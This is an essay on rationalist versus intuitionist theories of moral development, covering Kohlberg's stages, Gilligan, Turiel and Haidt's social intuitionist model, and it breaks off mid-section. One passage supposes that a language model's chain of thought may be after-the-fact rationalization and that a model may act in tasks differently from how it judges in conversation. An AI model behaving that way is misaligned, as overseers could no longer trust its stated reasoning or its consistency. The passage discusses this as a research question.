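# Rationalist versus intuitionist accounts of moral development

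## What do the rationalist and intuitionist accounts claim?

Moral development is the process through which people come to tell right from wrong and, ideally, to act accordingly. Psychologists have two main accounts of what drives it. On the rationalist account, people reach their moral judgments by reasoning, and they develop morally as their reasoning improves. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget developed an early version in the 1930s, and the American psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg later built a large research programme on it. On the intuitionist account, quick intuitions produce most moral judgments, and people mostly use reasoning afterwards to defend them. The best-known statement of this view is Jonathan Haidt's *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (2001). Reasoning-based theories led the field from the 1960s to the 2000s, according to *Individual and Environmental Correlates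 of Adolescents’ Moral Decision-Making in Moral Dilemmas*, and intuitionist models have been prominent since.

Suppose a nine-year-old girl finds a wallet on the way home from school. It holds forty pounds and a bus pass with an old man's photograph, and nobody has seen her pick it up. She thinks keeping the money would be wrong. When her brother asks why, she says the man might need it for food. The next morning she hands the wallet in at the school office.

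A rationalist would say that the girl imagined the loss from the owner's side, weighed it against what she could buy, and concluded that the money was still his. When she answers her brother, she is describing that reasoning, perhaps clumsily. On this account, she hands in the wallet because she has understood that she ought to. At five she might have said only that people who keep wallets get into trouble, and the rationalist attributes the change over the four years since to better reasoning.

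An intuitionist would say that the girl feels a small pang when she sees the old man's face in the photograph and immediately judges what is right, without weighing reasons. She looks for a reason only when her brother asks for one, and she settles on something that sounds right from what adults say about other people's property. On this account, she takes the wallet to the office because having it in her bag makes her uncomfortable. Since she was five, many small episodes with siblings and classmates have sharpened her feelings about what belongs to whom, while her ability to explain herself has developed separately.

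The girl's behavior fits both accounts, but her response to a counterargument could help distinguish them. Suppose her brother shows her that the man is rich and will never notice. If the man's need convinced her, her verdict should weaken. If she reached the verdict first, she will probably keep it and look for another reason. This is a weak test, since she may have had several reasons from the start and mentioned only one.

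### The terms

A moral judgment is a verdict that an act, person or practice is right or wrong. Haidt defines such judgments in relation to the virtues that a culture or subculture expects of everyone. He deliberately keeps the definition broad, noting that people in health-conscious circles look down morally on those who eat cheeseburgers.

Moral reasoning is thinking that moves in steps from considerations to a moral judgment. Some of the steps can be unconscious, but at least a few must be conscious. Kohlberg accepted this condition. In a passage that Haidt quotes, he and two co-authors described moral reasoning as "the conscious process of using ordinary moral language". Without the condition, a rationalist could reply that the girl's pang was itself very fast reasoning, and the two accounts would then differ only in vocabulary.

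A moral intuition is a moral judgment that appears in the mind without awareness of the steps that led to it. Haidt adds that it comes with a feeling of good or bad, like or dislike. He warns against treating the contrast between intuition and reasoning as a contrast between emotion and thought. He counts intuition as a kind of cognition because the mind has taken in a situation and evaluated it, even though the person is unaware of the process.

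Post-hoc rationalization means giving reasons for a judgment or act that those reasons did not produce. It can be sincere, and the reasons can be good. For example, the old man may well need his forty pounds, even if that thought did not lead to the girl's judgment.

The word "intuitionist" already had a different meaning in moral philosophy. Philosophers such as G. E. Moore and W. D. Ross held that some moral truths are self-evident, so a thoughtful person can know them without inferring them from anything else. The psychological theory concerns only what causes people's judgments. Haidt says explicitly that he is describing how people judge, not recommending it, and he cites the psychologist Jonathan Baron's work on the harm that following moral intuitions can do in public policy and public health. "Rationalist" also has a separate meaning in philosophy, where it refers to the view that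 reason alone can discover moral principles. Someone could think that reason is the right way to find out what morality requires and also that few people ordinarily use it.

The psychological dispute descends from a philosophical one. David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that we can learn by reasoning that an act will kill many innocent people, but that this gives us no grounds to oppose the act unless we already care about them. Reason, he wrote, "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". Immanuel Kant held that any rational agent can work out the right thing to do by asking whether she could will the rule behind her act as a law for everyone. Piaget's studies of children began a tradition in psychology that centred on reasoning, and Kohlberg (1968), in *The Child as a Moral Philosopher*, placed his work in the line from Kant that treats morality as a form of judging. According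 to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Development*, many philosophers resented research that seemed to confirm Kant's ethics and disconfirm its rivals, as if evolution had destined humanity to follow the categorical imperative.

### Four claims under one name

People who argue over rationalism and intuitionism are often arguing over different things. At least four questions are in play:

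1. What causes a moral judgment when someone makes it?
2. What changes as a child grows up morally?
3. What governs conduct?
4. What can instruction do?

Rationalists claim that reasoning causes moral judgments, and that feelings such as sympathy may be inputs to that reasoning. Haidt claims that reasoning is rarely the direct cause. He expects exceptions mainly when the first intuition is weak and the person has the capacity to think the matter through. Rationalists and Haidt therefore disagree about how often reasoning causes judgments, so a single clear case of someone reasoning their way to a judgment would not refute him.

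Guglielmo (2015), in *Moral judgment as information processing*, separates the information that guides a moral judgment from the psychological process that produces it. He describes an experiment in which the psychologist Fiery Cushman gave people stories about Jenny, who is welding in a sculpture class. The stories varied in whether Jenny wanted to burn her partner, whether she believed the welding would do so, and whether the partner was harmed. How wrong people thought her act was depended on her wishes and beliefs, and hardly at all on the outcome. How much they blamed her depended on all three. People could draw these distinctions by working through the facts or by responding to them at a glance, so the pattern of answers doesn't favor either the rationalist or the intuitionist account.

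Both accounts hold that children do more than absorb the rules adults give them. Kohlberg reported that children have many ways of judging that do not come in any obvious way from parents, teachers or peers. He arranged these in six ordered stages, defined by the form of a person's reasons and not by the verdict. Haidt also thinks that morality starts inside the child, but as a set of partly innate intuitions, some of which the surrounding culture strengthens while others fade.

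An anecdote can do little to decide between the rationalist and intuitionist accounts, as a story in Kohlberg's (1971) *Indoctrination Versus Relativity in Value Education* shows. At four, Kohlberg's son stopped eating meat, saying it was bad to kill animals. His parents argued with him about justified and unjustified killing, but he stayed a vegetarian for six months. Kohlberg took this as a sign that children's basic values do not come from their parents. An intuitionist can explain the same events by saying that the boy felt for the animals and had a one-line reason to offer, and that even his father, a Harvard professor who specialized in moral reasoning, could not argue him out of it.

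*Philosophical Moorings* (2021) places Piaget and Kohlberg in a tradition going back to Plato, which holds that to know the good is to choose it, so moral knowledge is enough to motivate action. Haidt holds that what people do is more closely related to their moral emotions than to their moral reasoning. In one of Kohlberg's dilemmas, a man named Heinz steals an overpriced drug to save his dying wife. Kohlberg said in a lecture that, in a national survey of a representative sample of American adults, 75 percent called the theft wrong, though most said they might do it. That looks like a judgment-action gap, a difference between what someone judges right and what they do, which would count against the Platonic view. But people's predictions about how they would act in an emergency are weak evidence of how they would actually act. A defender of the Platonic view can also answer that these people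 did not really know what was good in Heinz's case, and that full knowledge would have moved them. This answer is consistent, but it makes the view hard to test, because anyone who fails to act can then be said not to have really known what was good.

Kohlberg opposed preaching and mocked the practice of teaching children a "bag of virtues" such as honesty and loyalty, because people agree on the words but disagree on what they require. He also knew that children learn many things nobody meant to teach them. His second-grade son, for example, explained that the bad boys were the ones who didn't put their books back and got yelled at. Kohlberg thought children benefit from contact with people whose moral thinking is more mature than their own. Haidt doubts that classes in reasoning carry over to life outside the classroom, and would rather change the culture in which young people live. His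 example is the "just community" schools that Kohlberg himself founded in the 1970s, where students made and enforced their own rules and teachers had one vote each, like everyone else. Rationalists and Haidt could agree on how to run such a school but disagree about why it works. A rationalist can say that these schools gave students practice in thinking about justice, while for Haidt, years of acting as equals would gradually shape their intuitions.

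A person can accept some of these claims and reject others. Suppose the girl with the wallet had to work out at seven why people should not keep what they find, and by nine sees it immediately. Then intuition caused her judgment about the wallet, but she developed that intuition through reasoning. Or suppose a man concludes after honest thought that he should visit his mother more often, and does not go. His reasoning produced the judgment but did not determine his conduct. Haidt holds an intuitionist view of judgment, but he also thinks that reasons do change minds, mostly other people's, by prompting them to see a case in a new way and so to have a new intuition about it.

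Evidence on one question is therefore not evidence on the others. An experiment in which people cannot defend a verdict is evidence about what caused the verdict, but not about whether years of argument shaped the intuition behind it or whether they will act on it.

### The same questions about language models

Companies that build AI systems now face a version of this dispute because of how they make language models, which are programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. In the first phase, pretraining, developers run a neural network, which is a very large set of adjustable numbers, over an enormous body of text. The network predicts each next word or word fragment, and the training procedure adjusts the numbers to make the actual continuation a little more likely. The resulting model can continue almost any text, including either side of a moral argument. In fine-tuning,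 developers train it further on a smaller set of example conversations in which an assistant answers the way they want. In reinforcement learning, the model produces responses, a person or a program scores them, and the procedure makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely. The score doesn't include a reason why a response was good. Many models also write a chain of thought, which is text that works through the problem before the answer or action. The model computes each new word partly from the words already written, so the chain of thought can affect the answer, but the method doesn't guarantee that it will.

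Several developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, now write documents with names such as "constitution" or "model specification" that describe how their models should behave and in places explain why. A developer who trains a model on these explanations is relying on an uncertain answer to the question about instruction. The other questions also apply to models. A chain of thought that ends in a moral verdict may have produced the verdict or may be post-hoc rationalization, and a model that gives the right verdict in conversation may still act differently when it uses tools to complete a task.

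The human dispute is useful here mainly because it separates reasons in training from reasoning at decision time, which developers might otherwise treat as one thing. Reasons in training are explanations, in the text a model learns from, of why conduct is right. Reasoning at decision time is what the model writes or computes when it has to choose. Either could matter without the other. If models resembled people as Haidt describes them, explanations in training might still change behaviour by shaping the model's immediate responses, while the reasoning it displayed when choosing had little effect.

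It is hard to guess from first principles whether models resemble people in this way. In a table contrasting the two systems, Haidt lists reasoning as a process that could move to any rule-following organism or machine, and intuition as one that depends on the brain and body that house it. By that table, a machine should fit the rationalist account. But he also describes the brain as a network that tunes up slowly and can then evaluate complex situations quickly, which describes a trained language model fairly well, except that the model has no body.

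## Do people develop morally through stages of reasoning?

The rationalist account makes its most definite claims about what changes as a child grows up, and Piaget made the first of them. For *The Moral Judgment of the Child* (1932), he questioned children about rules and wrongdoing. The younger ones thought rules came from adults or God and nobody could change them. From about age ten or eleven, children thought people could change a rule if everyone agreed. Their view of wrongdoing shifted at around the same age. In a pair of stories that Crain (1985) retells in *Kohlberg's Stages of Moral Development*, one boy breaks fifteen cups while trying to help his mother, and another breaks one cup while trying to steal cookies. Younger children thought the first boy had done worse because he had done more damage. Older children were more likely to judge by the boys' intentions.

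Piaget took these answers as signs of two kinds of morality, which he called heteronomous and autonomous. In heteronomous morality, the child looks up to authorities, thinks fairness means obeying them, and wants offenders to suffer. In autonomous morality, children respect one another as equals and think fairness means reciprocity. Snarey and Samuelson (2014), in *Lawrence Kohlberg's Revolutionary Ideas*, note that Piaget expected social life, especially with other children, to move a child from the first to the second. When no adult is there to end a quarrel with an order, two seven-year-olds have to find terms they both accept.

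The story of the cups is a hard test of whether young children understand intentions. The boy with the better motive also does far more damage, so a child who picks him as the worse boy may have noticed the motive but given it less weight than the damage.

### Kohlberg's interviews

Piaget's sequence more or less ended at age 12. Kohlberg thought that moral reasoning might keep developing through adolescence, as general reasoning does. For his 1958 doctoral dissertation, he interviewed boys aged 10, 13 and 16 from middle- and lower-class families in Chicago. Crain says there were 72 boys, while Snarey and Samuelson say 84. Kohlberg later added girls, younger children, delinquents and people in other countries, but the Chicago boys remained his core sample.

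Kohlberg's method, the Moral Judgment Interview, is a series of dilemmas with follow-up questions. In the best known, the Heinz dilemma, Heinz's wife has cancer, and a druggist has discovered a form of radium that might save her. The druggist paid $200 for the radium and charges $2,000 for a small dose. Heinz can borrow only $1,000, and the druggist refuses to lower the price or wait for the rest, so Heinz breaks into the store and steals the drug. The interviewer asks whether he should have done it, and why. The interviewer also asks whether Heinz had a right to the drug, whether he violated the druggist's rights, and what sentence the judge should give him. Scorers then assign the person's reasons to one of the six stages, and those working independently agreed closely.

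1. Obedience and punishment. What is right is what powerful authorities allow, and punishment proves that an act was wrong. A typical child says that Heinz was wrong because stealing is against the law and he will get punished.
2. Exchange. Different people want different things, and each may pursue his own interests, often by trading favors. According to one boy, it depended on what Heinz wanted. He could steal the drug to keep his wife alive, but he was free not to if he preferred a younger, better-looking one.
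3. Good relationships. People should have good motives and live up to what family and community expect. Don, aged 13, blamed the druggist for overcharging and letting someone die. Heinz loved his wife, he said, and anyone would have tried to save her.
4. Social order. People should obey laws and do their duty so that society keeps working. Many at this stage sympathize with Heinz but can't condone the theft. One said that if everybody acted on his own beliefs about right and wrong, there would be chaos.
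5. Social contract and rights. Laws are agreements that people should change by democratic means, but some rights come before any law. One young man said that Heinz had a duty to save his wife because life matters more than property, and that the judge should punish him only lightly.
6. Universal principles. Justice means giving everyone's claims equal respect, which a person can check by imagining himself in each position. If the druggist did not know whether he would turn out to be himself or the dying wife, he would agree that life comes first. (Crain constructs this answer to illustrate the theory; it does not come from an interview.)

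Kohlberg called the first two stages preconventional, because the child does not yet reason as a member of society. Stages 3 and 4 are conventional. Stages 5 and 6 are postconventional, because people at these stages ask what any society should protect before asking what their own requires.

People at the same stage can reach opposite verdicts. A Stage 1 child may approve of the theft because Heinz asked first, didn't take anything big and won't get punished. People can also give the same verdict, in nearly the same words, at different stages. A Stage 1 child and a Stage 4 adult may both say that Heinz broke the law, but only the adult can explain what laws are for.

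This way of scoring lets Kohlberg compare people who hold very different beliefs, but it leaves the theory incomplete as an account of what causes moral judgments. If two boys both reason at Stage 1 and disagree about Heinz, their stage can't explain the disagreement. An intuitionist would say that each boy reacted to the story and then defended his reaction with the kind of reason available to him at his age. Kohlberg's partial answer was that people who reason at Stage 6 should reach the same verdict, because the only fair solution to the Heinz dilemma is to save the wife. But this answer covers only Stage 6, and Kohlberg had trouble finding people who reasoned at that stage.

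### What Kohlberg meant by a stage

Kohlberg adopted Piaget's strict idea of a stage as a general way of thinking, which should therefore show up across many problems. A child who reasons about Heinz in terms of trading favors should reason similarly about promises, for example by saying that you never know when you will need the other person. Everyone should also go through the stages in the same order, without skipping any or going back, although many people stop partway.

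Later stages are supposed to absorb earlier ones. People at Stage 4 still understand that Heinz meant well, but they add that society would break down if everyone with a good motive stole. Kohlberg used this to justify calling later stages better, not just later. The psychologist James Rest found some support for this when he showed adolescents arguments from different stages. They understood the lower-stage arguments but disliked them, and they preferred the highest stage they heard, whether or not they fully understood it. That preference is awkward for rationalists, because people who prefer an argument they can't fully follow are probably not weighing its merits step by step.

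Finally, Kohlberg held that people go through the stages in the same order in every culture. He accepted that cultures teach different beliefs. One child may learn that it is wrong to fight when insulted and another that it is fine, but at Stage 1 both will talk about whether they will get punished. Years later, at Stage 4, the first may say that constant fighting would lead to anarchy, and the second that society would fall apart if nobody defended their honor.

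Kohlberg held that people move up a stage because they run into problems that their present way of thinking can't handle, not simply because they get older or because adults teach them the stages. Suppose a man says that everyone must obey the law because society depends on it, and a woman replies that Nazi Germany was well organized. He can't answer her from his present view, and if he takes the counterexample seriously, he may start to ask what makes a law worth obeying, which is a step toward Stage 5. Kohlberg also emphasized chances to take other people's perspectives. Children who settle their own disputes find out how others see things and have to work out terms that suit everyone. This account of development is the most strongly rationalist part of the theory, because it makes reasoning the cause of development as well as the thing that develops. It also led Kohlberg's students to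 try out classroom discussions of dilemmas.

### Testing the sequence

Younger children give more Stage 1 and 2 answers than older ones, but this doesn't show that any particular child moved through the stages in order. To find that out, researchers have to interview the same people repeatedly. The first two major studies of this kind, published in 1969 and 1973, interviewed teenagers at three-year intervals. Most stayed at the same stage or moved up one, but some seemed to skip a stage and others seemed to move back.

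Kohlberg responded by rewriting his scoring system, which he already thought gave too much weight to what people said and too little to their reasoning. He and his colleagues developed the new scoring manual from interviews with seven of the original boys, held every three or four years for two decades, and then applied it to 51 others from the same sample. In *A Longitudinal Study of Moral Judgment* (1983), Anne Colby, Kohlberg and colleagues reported that none of the 51 skipped a stage and only about 6 percent showed signs of regressing. According to Crain, four other longitudinal studies got similar results, though two found more regression, up to 15 percent.

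The 51 test cases were kept separate from the seven used to write the manual, which answers much of the reasonable suspicion that arises when a theorist gets bad results, changes the measure and then gets good ones. The absence of skipping is also more impressive than it may look, because a boy who moved quickly could have passed through a whole stage in the three or four years between interviews. The evidence for consistency is weaker. Across nine dilemmas, people gave answers at their main stage only about two-thirds of the time.

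The new scoring also made the higher stages harder to reach. Stage 4 had been the most common stage by age 16 under the old system, but under the new one it did not become dominant until the men were in their twenties and thirties. Stage 5 first appeared in the mid-twenties and never became common. Kohlberg stopped scoring Stage 6 because researchers weren't finding people who consistently reasoned that way and they couldn't distinguish it from Stage 5 using his dilemmas, though he still called it a theoretical stage. The lack of evidence for Stage 6 is a serious problem for the theory because he had defined the whole sequence by its endpoint.

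Studies in other countries show much the same split between the lower and higher stages. *The Moral Development of the Child* reports that John Snarey reviewed 45 studies in 27 countries in 1985 and concluded that the stages up to about Stage 4 could be regarded as universal. A later review of 75 studies in 23 countries found evidence that the first four stages may be universal, according to *Recognizing Moral Identity as a Cultural Construct*. The higher stages are much less widespread. Snarey and Samuelson write that principled reasoning appears to some degree in complex societies with extensive education, such as India, Japan and Taiwan. In isolated villages, researchers have rarely found adults beyond Stage 3.

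Kohlberg explained Stage 3 reasoning in villages by saying that norms of care and empathy work well where everyone knows everyone, so nothing pushes people to think about impersonal laws. People who move to a city find that these norms don't govern strangers. This fits his view that problems drive development, but it also suggests that Stage 4 is a solution to the problems of living among strangers, which makes it less obvious that a villager who reasons at Stage 3 is missing anything.

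Kohlberg's scoring manual may miss some higher-stage reasoning outside the West. *The History and the Future of the Psychology of Filial Piety* describes how researchers who used his dilemmas in Chinese societies couldn't score many of the answers. Confucian ethics centers on duties to parents, while Kohlberg defined the higher stages by a Western idea of individual rights. Snarey and Samuelson accept part of this criticism. They think the stages come in the same order across cultures, but that people outside the West reason from genuine ethical principles that the manual leaves out.

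Even if people pass through the stages in order, the later ones aren't necessarily better. *Hierarchical Structure of Moral Stages Assessed by a Sorting Task* (Boom, Brugman and van der Heijden, 2001) tested whether people at least see them as better. The researchers asked 553 Dutch university students and 196 Russian high school students to sort three sets of nine statements from simplistic to wise, regardless of whether they agreed with the choice being defended. The statements in each set, adapted from Kohlberg's manual, all defended the same choice in a dilemma but ranged from Stage 1 to Stage 5, with half-stages in between. One set defended stealing the drug and another opposed it, so the manual evidently contains arguments on both sides at every level.

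On average, people's rankings resembled Kohlberg's order. In one group of Dutch students, the correlation with his order averaged 0.59, where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 no relation. Among the youngest Russians it was 0.34. No alternative order fit the data better. But the Dutch students did not reliably rank Stage 5 above Stage 4, and the Russians' rankings did not clearly follow the order beyond Stage 3. Individuals were also very inconsistent. Only 2 of the 749 ranked the stages identically in all three sets.

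Boom and colleagues had predicted that participants would have trouble ordering the highest stages. They reasoned that people can see what is wrong with the ways of thinking they have outgrown, but can't yet tell apart the ones they haven't reached. Consistent with this, students who scored higher on a separate test of moral reasoning came closer to Kohlberg's order. But this explanation makes the highest stages hard to test by sorting, because a defender can always explain a failure to rank Stage 5 above Stage 4 by saying that the participants had not reached Stage 5. Boom and colleagues also say that the self-criticism that moves people up a stage need not be conscious. This is a large concession, because both Kohlberg and Haidt define moral reasoning as at least partly conscious.

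### Rest's test and Gilligan's objection

Rest went further in the same direction when he developed the Defining Issues Test in the 1970s. The test presents a dilemma and a list of questions someone might ask about it. People rate and rank the questions by importance, and don't have to explain their answers. Kohlberg doubted that anyone could learn much from ratings, and teased the test's users by comparing it to alchemy.

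In *A Neo-Kohlbergian Approach*, Rest, Narvaez and colleagues (1999) defended the test by criticizing the interview. They argued that people know what they have concluded but often not how they got there, so asking for explanations is a poor way to find out how they think. They also observed that Kohlberg's interviewees tended to sound like the philosopher John Rawls, whose theory Kohlberg used to define Stage 6, while the interviewees of his critic Carol Gilligan sounded like gender feminists.

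Rest and colleagues replaced the stages with three "schemas", general patterns of knowledge that people use to make sense of new situations. The personal interests schema combines Stages 2 and 3. The maintaining norms schema is close to Stage 4, and the postconventional schema covers any view that bases obligations on shared ideals that are open to debate. People have several ways of thinking at once and use the more advanced ones more often over time, rather than moving from one to the next in steps. Kohlberg's own data are compatible with this. In *Changes in moral reasoning from age 10 to 24*, a chart based on the Colby study, Stage 3 rises and then falls while Stage 4 steadily increases.

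Postconventional thinking is much more common on the Defining Issues Test than in interviews. Rest and colleagues count this as an advantage, since recognizing a good argument is easier than producing one. But a person may pick a question because it sounds impressive, without being able to reason in the way it suggests. Other critics have said that tests in this tradition actually measure political liberalism. Rest and colleagues agree that moral reasoning and liberalism are correlated, but say they are distinct, as height and weight are.

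Gilligan, who had worked with Kohlberg at Harvard, argued in *In a Different Voice* (1982) that he had derived his scale from the answers of boys and so treated a concern with justice and rights as the mature form of morality. She thought women more often see moral problems in terms of care and responsibility to particular people, an approach that Kohlberg's scoring tends to place at Stage 3. Her example was two eleven-year-olds, Jake and Amy. Jake said that Heinz should steal the drug because life is worth more than money. Amy worried that Heinz might go to jail and leave his wife without help if she got sick again, and thought that he and the druggist should talk it through. Amy's answers appeared to be a full stage lower than Jake's on Kohlberg's scale.

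If the scale were biased in this way, women should score lower than men. *Sex Differences in the Development of Moral Reasoning* (Lawrence Walker, 1984) reviewed 108 samples and found no sex difference in most of them. Where adult men did score higher, they usually had more education or better jobs. *Gender Differences in Moral Orientation* (Sara Jaffee and Janet Hyde, 2000) tested the other half of the claim with a meta-analysis, which statistically pools earlier studies. Women used care reasoning more than men by 0.28 of a standard deviation, and men used justice reasoning more by 0.19. Both differences are small, and the two sexes overlap almost entirely.

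Gilligan therefore seems to have been wrong that Kohlberg's scale marks women down, but she may still have been right that it undervalues care. Rest and colleagues concede something close to this when they say that Kohlberg's approach works best for laws and institutions, where impartiality is a virtue, and has much less to offer on how to treat friends and family, where people admire loyalty.

### Moral rules and conventions

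Piaget and Kohlberg both thought that young children, at the lowest stages, see all rules alike, as things adults enforce. Elliot Turiel, a student of Kohlberg's, doubted this, and in the 1970s he devised a way to test it. A researcher tells a child about someone breaking a rule, for example by pushing another child off a swing or by wearing pajamas to school. If the child says this was wrong, the researcher asks why, whether it would still be wrong if the teacher allowed it, and whether it would be wrong at another school or in another country. Turiel classified a judgment as moral if the child thought the act was wrong everywhere and whatever the authorities said. If permission or a change of place made the act acceptable, he classified the judgment as conventional.

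Most children distinguished moral rules from conventional ones by their fourth birthday, and often earlier. They said that hitting was wrong even if the teacher permitted it, because it hurts, but that calling a teacher by her first name was wrong only if there was a rule against it. Kohlberg, by contrast, would expect children of that age to equate wrongness with punishment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* calls the children's answers an overwhelming victory for Turiel over Piaget and Kohlberg.

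Turiel's findings count against Kohlberg's account of the early stages, but Turiel is still a rationalist. Like Piaget and Kohlberg, he thinks children work out morality by reflecting on what they experience. In his view, they are not born knowing the difference between moral rules and conventions, and they do not pick it up from their parents. A child who sees one child hit another sees that the victim is hurt and concludes that hitting is wrong. Wearing pajamas to school hurts no one, so the child has to learn the rule against it from other people.

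Turiel's test of whether children distinguish moral rules from conventions can't establish that they do so by reasoning. It records only their answers, and a child who feels immediate distress at seeing someone hurt could give the same answers as one who reasons, including "because it hurts". Haidt, Koller and Dias (1993) developed this objection in *Affect, Culture, and Morality, or Is It Wrong to Eat Your Dog?*, using stories about offensive acts that harm nobody, such as cleaning a toilet with a flag. They questioned 360 people in Brazil and the United States. Students at elite universities treated these acts as matters of convention or personal preference, as Turiel would predict. Most of the others, especially in Brazil, treated them as moral matters, and in that group emotional reactions predicted the judgments better than beliefs about harm did.

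In *Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction*, Kelly, Stich and colleagues (2007) asked whether people always treat harmful acts in the way Turiel described. They pointed out that researchers had asked only about the kind of harm that happens in a schoolyard, even when the participants were psychopathic murderers in prison. They surveyed 1,635 adults online about a wider range of cases. In one case, an officer on a cargo ship gives a sailor five lashes for being drunk on duty. One version is set in 2004 and the other three hundred years ago, when almost everyone thought whipping was an appropriate punishment. If people always treated harmful acts in the way Turiel described, the date should make no difference. They found that the wider range of harms did not produce the pattern familiar from schoolyard cases.

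One weakness of the study is that participants were asked whether it was OK for the officer to whip the sailor, and people might excuse a man of his time while still thinking that whipping was wrong. In *The Morality of Harm*, Sousa, Holbrook and Piazza (2009) ran a modified version in which participants also explained their answers. They concluded that people do apply the moral pattern to harmful acts that they also consider unjust. Stich, Fessler and Kelly defended the original argument in their reply, *On the Morality of Harm*. This dispute about adults doesn't restore Kohlberg's Stage 1, because the children in Turiel's studies distinguished hitting from wearing pajamas.

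A finding about disgust is a bigger problem for Turiel's rationalism. Kelly and colleagues describe work by the philosopher Shaun Nichols in which American children judged disgusting breaches of etiquette to be serious, wrong everywhere and wrong whatever the authorities said. Nobody gets hurt in such cases, so the children can't have inferred the wrongness from harm to a victim. If disgust can produce most of the moral pattern without any harm to reason about, a child who shows that pattern has not necessarily reasoned.

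### What remains of the stages

Few developmental psychologists now defend all six stages as Kohlberg described them. One revision, by John Gibbs, keeps the first four and drops the postconventional level. As *Sociomoral Reasoning in Adults with ADHD* explains, Gibbs considered that level "existential" and not consistent across cultures. In his version, Stages 1 and 2 are immature and Stages 3 and 4 are mature, so an ordinary adult who cares about other people and understands why societies need rules has reached the highest stage. Gibbs's version fits the cross-cultural evidence much better than Kohlberg's.

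Other rationalists have given up fixed stages but still hold that reasoning drives moral development. *Moral Reasoning Enables Developmental and Societal Change* argues that reasoning about disagreements and dilemmas causes moral judgments to change from childhood to adulthood. In one of its examples, even young children who divide things among others try to balance equality against merit and need, and they get better at it as they grow older. This view is easier to defend than the claim that everyone goes through the same six stages, but it is harder to test, because the prediction that reasoning generally improves with age rules out few possible findings.

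Some recent evidence suggests that Kohlberg underestimated young children because he relied on what they could put into words. He associated Stage 6 with universalization, judging an act by asking what would happen if everyone did it. *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment* (2020) tested for this in children aged 4 to 11 by looking at their verdicts instead of their explanations. The stories involved acts that are harmless if one person does them but harmful if everyone does. The children's verdicts followed a pattern similar to adults'. Since almost nobody gives Stage 6 explanations in an interview, part of what Kohlberg measured between the ages of ten and thirty may have been a growing ability to explain judgments that people could already make.

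## Do moral reasons come after the judgment?

If children can make moral judgments before they can explain them, the explanations that Kohlberg collected may not describe how anyone reached a judgment. Haidt argued this in 2001 about both adults and children. He gives the example of a child who says that hitting is wrong because the hitter will get punished. Turiel had found that young children think hitting is wrong even when nobody punishes it, so the threat of punishment can't be what convinced them. Haidt thinks the child is offering a reason that sounds plausible, perhaps one she has heard from adults. If he is right, the research on moral stages mostly records which justifications people of different ages and communities find acceptable.

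### Haidt's four arguments

One of Haidt's arguments is that people judge conduct in the same quick way they react to words and faces. In laboratory studies, a pleasant or unpleasant word or face changes how long people take to evaluate whatever appears next, which means they have begun to react to the first word or face within a quarter of a second. People who watch five seconds of someone's behavior form almost the same impression as people who watch for much longer. Haidt thinks Kohlberg's interviews hid these quick judgments because a stranger who challenges every answer forces people to reason much more than they normally would. This is an argument by analogy. Disliking a face in a quarter of a second doesn't show that anyone can judge Heinz that fast, and Haidt presented his model only as a plausible alternative.

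He also argues that when people do reason about moral questions, they reason like a lawyer defending a client rather than like a judge. In one study he cites, students with strong views on the death penalty read research on both sides, accepted the findings that supported their views, and criticized the rest. In another, people expecting to discuss an issue shifted their views toward their partner's known opinion before the conversation started. But biased reasoning can still affect a judgment. A student who finds flaws only in her opponents' studies may become more certain as a result of that reasoning.

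Haidt's most important argument, which resembles Rest's criticism of Kohlberg's interviews, is that people often don't know how they reached their judgments. When asked why they think an act is wrong, they look for a reason their culture accepts and sincerely believe it led to their judgment. Turiel and colleagues had found that people who believe life begins at conception generally oppose abortion, and concluded that the belief leads to the judgment. Haidt replied that the judgment could just as well lead to the belief. The correlation fits both explanations, as do most of the interviews on which rationalists had relied.

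Haidt's remaining argument, that conduct follows moral emotion more closely than moral reasoning, concerns what people do and not how they judge.

### The social intuitionist model

Haidt proposed the social intuitionist model to replace the rationalist account. The model has six links between intuition, reasoning and the influence of other people, all of which can occur in a single conversation.

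Dana tells her sister Ruth that their cousin Leah has read her fifteen-year-old daughter's diary. Ruth feels at once that this was wrong, which is the intuitive judgment link. When Dana asks what was so bad about it, Ruth looks for arguments for the view she already has, which is the post hoc reasoning link. She thinks that the girl will stop confiding in her mother and that a diary is private.

Ruth then asks Dana to imagine their own mother reading the diary that Dana kept at that age. Dana remembers what was in it, feels her face go hot, and now agrees that Leah did wrong. Haidt calls this reasoned persuasion. Ruth's words changed Dana's mind by giving her a new intuition, and a more rigorous argument might have had no effect. Social persuasion had begun a minute earlier, when Dana saw that her sister was indignant and started to lean Ruth's way before hearing any reasons.

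The other two links, private reflection and reasoned judgment, need only one person. In private reflection, looking at the matter from someone else's side produces a second intuition that competes with the first. Ruth pictures Leah awake at two in the morning, with her daughter not home and not answering her phone, and reading the diary begins to seem forgivable. In reasoned judgment, a person argues her way to a conclusion that goes against her intuition. Dana already thinks parents may search a child's room if they have good reason to suspect drugs. She can't find a relevant difference between a drawer and a diary, so she concludes that Leah was entitled to look, although it still feels wrong to her. Haidt expects that feeling to persist beneath her conclusion.

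Reasoning changes a judgment in three of these links: reasoned persuasion, private reflection and reasoned judgment. Haidt expects the last two, which happen in private, to be rarer because people seldom use reasoning to question themselves, though he makes an exception for philosophers and for cases where a person's intuitions conflict. If Dana had started with an equally strong feeling on Leah's side, Haidt would expect the sisters' arguments to have little effect, or even to drive them further apart.

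The model is hard to refute because it includes so much. Private reflection, for instance, is close to the perspective-taking that Kohlberg emphasized, so a rationalist could claim it too. Haidt also had no data on how often each link operates. He did suggest some signs that people are reasoning after the verdict: they try to change the facts of the case, keep their verdict even when the facts change a great deal, and take a while to give their first reason.

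### Julie and Mark

Haidt's best-known example comes from *Moral dumbfounding* (Björklund, Haidt and Murphy, 2000), a report on interviews with about 30 undergraduates at the University of Virginia. Lund University's psychology department published the report in a series, but it never appeared in a journal.

The story that made the study famous is about Julie and Mark, a brother and sister traveling in France on vacation from college. One night they decide to have sex, thinking it would be interesting and fun. Julie is on the pill and Mark uses a condom. They enjoy it, decide not to do it again, and keep it a secret that makes them feel closer. The interviewer asked each student whether this was OK, then argued against anyone who said no. If students mentioned birth defects, the interviewer reminded them of the contraception. If they thought Julie or Mark would get hurt, he pointed out that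 neither had been harmed. He also argued that an act isn't wrong just because it is disgusting.

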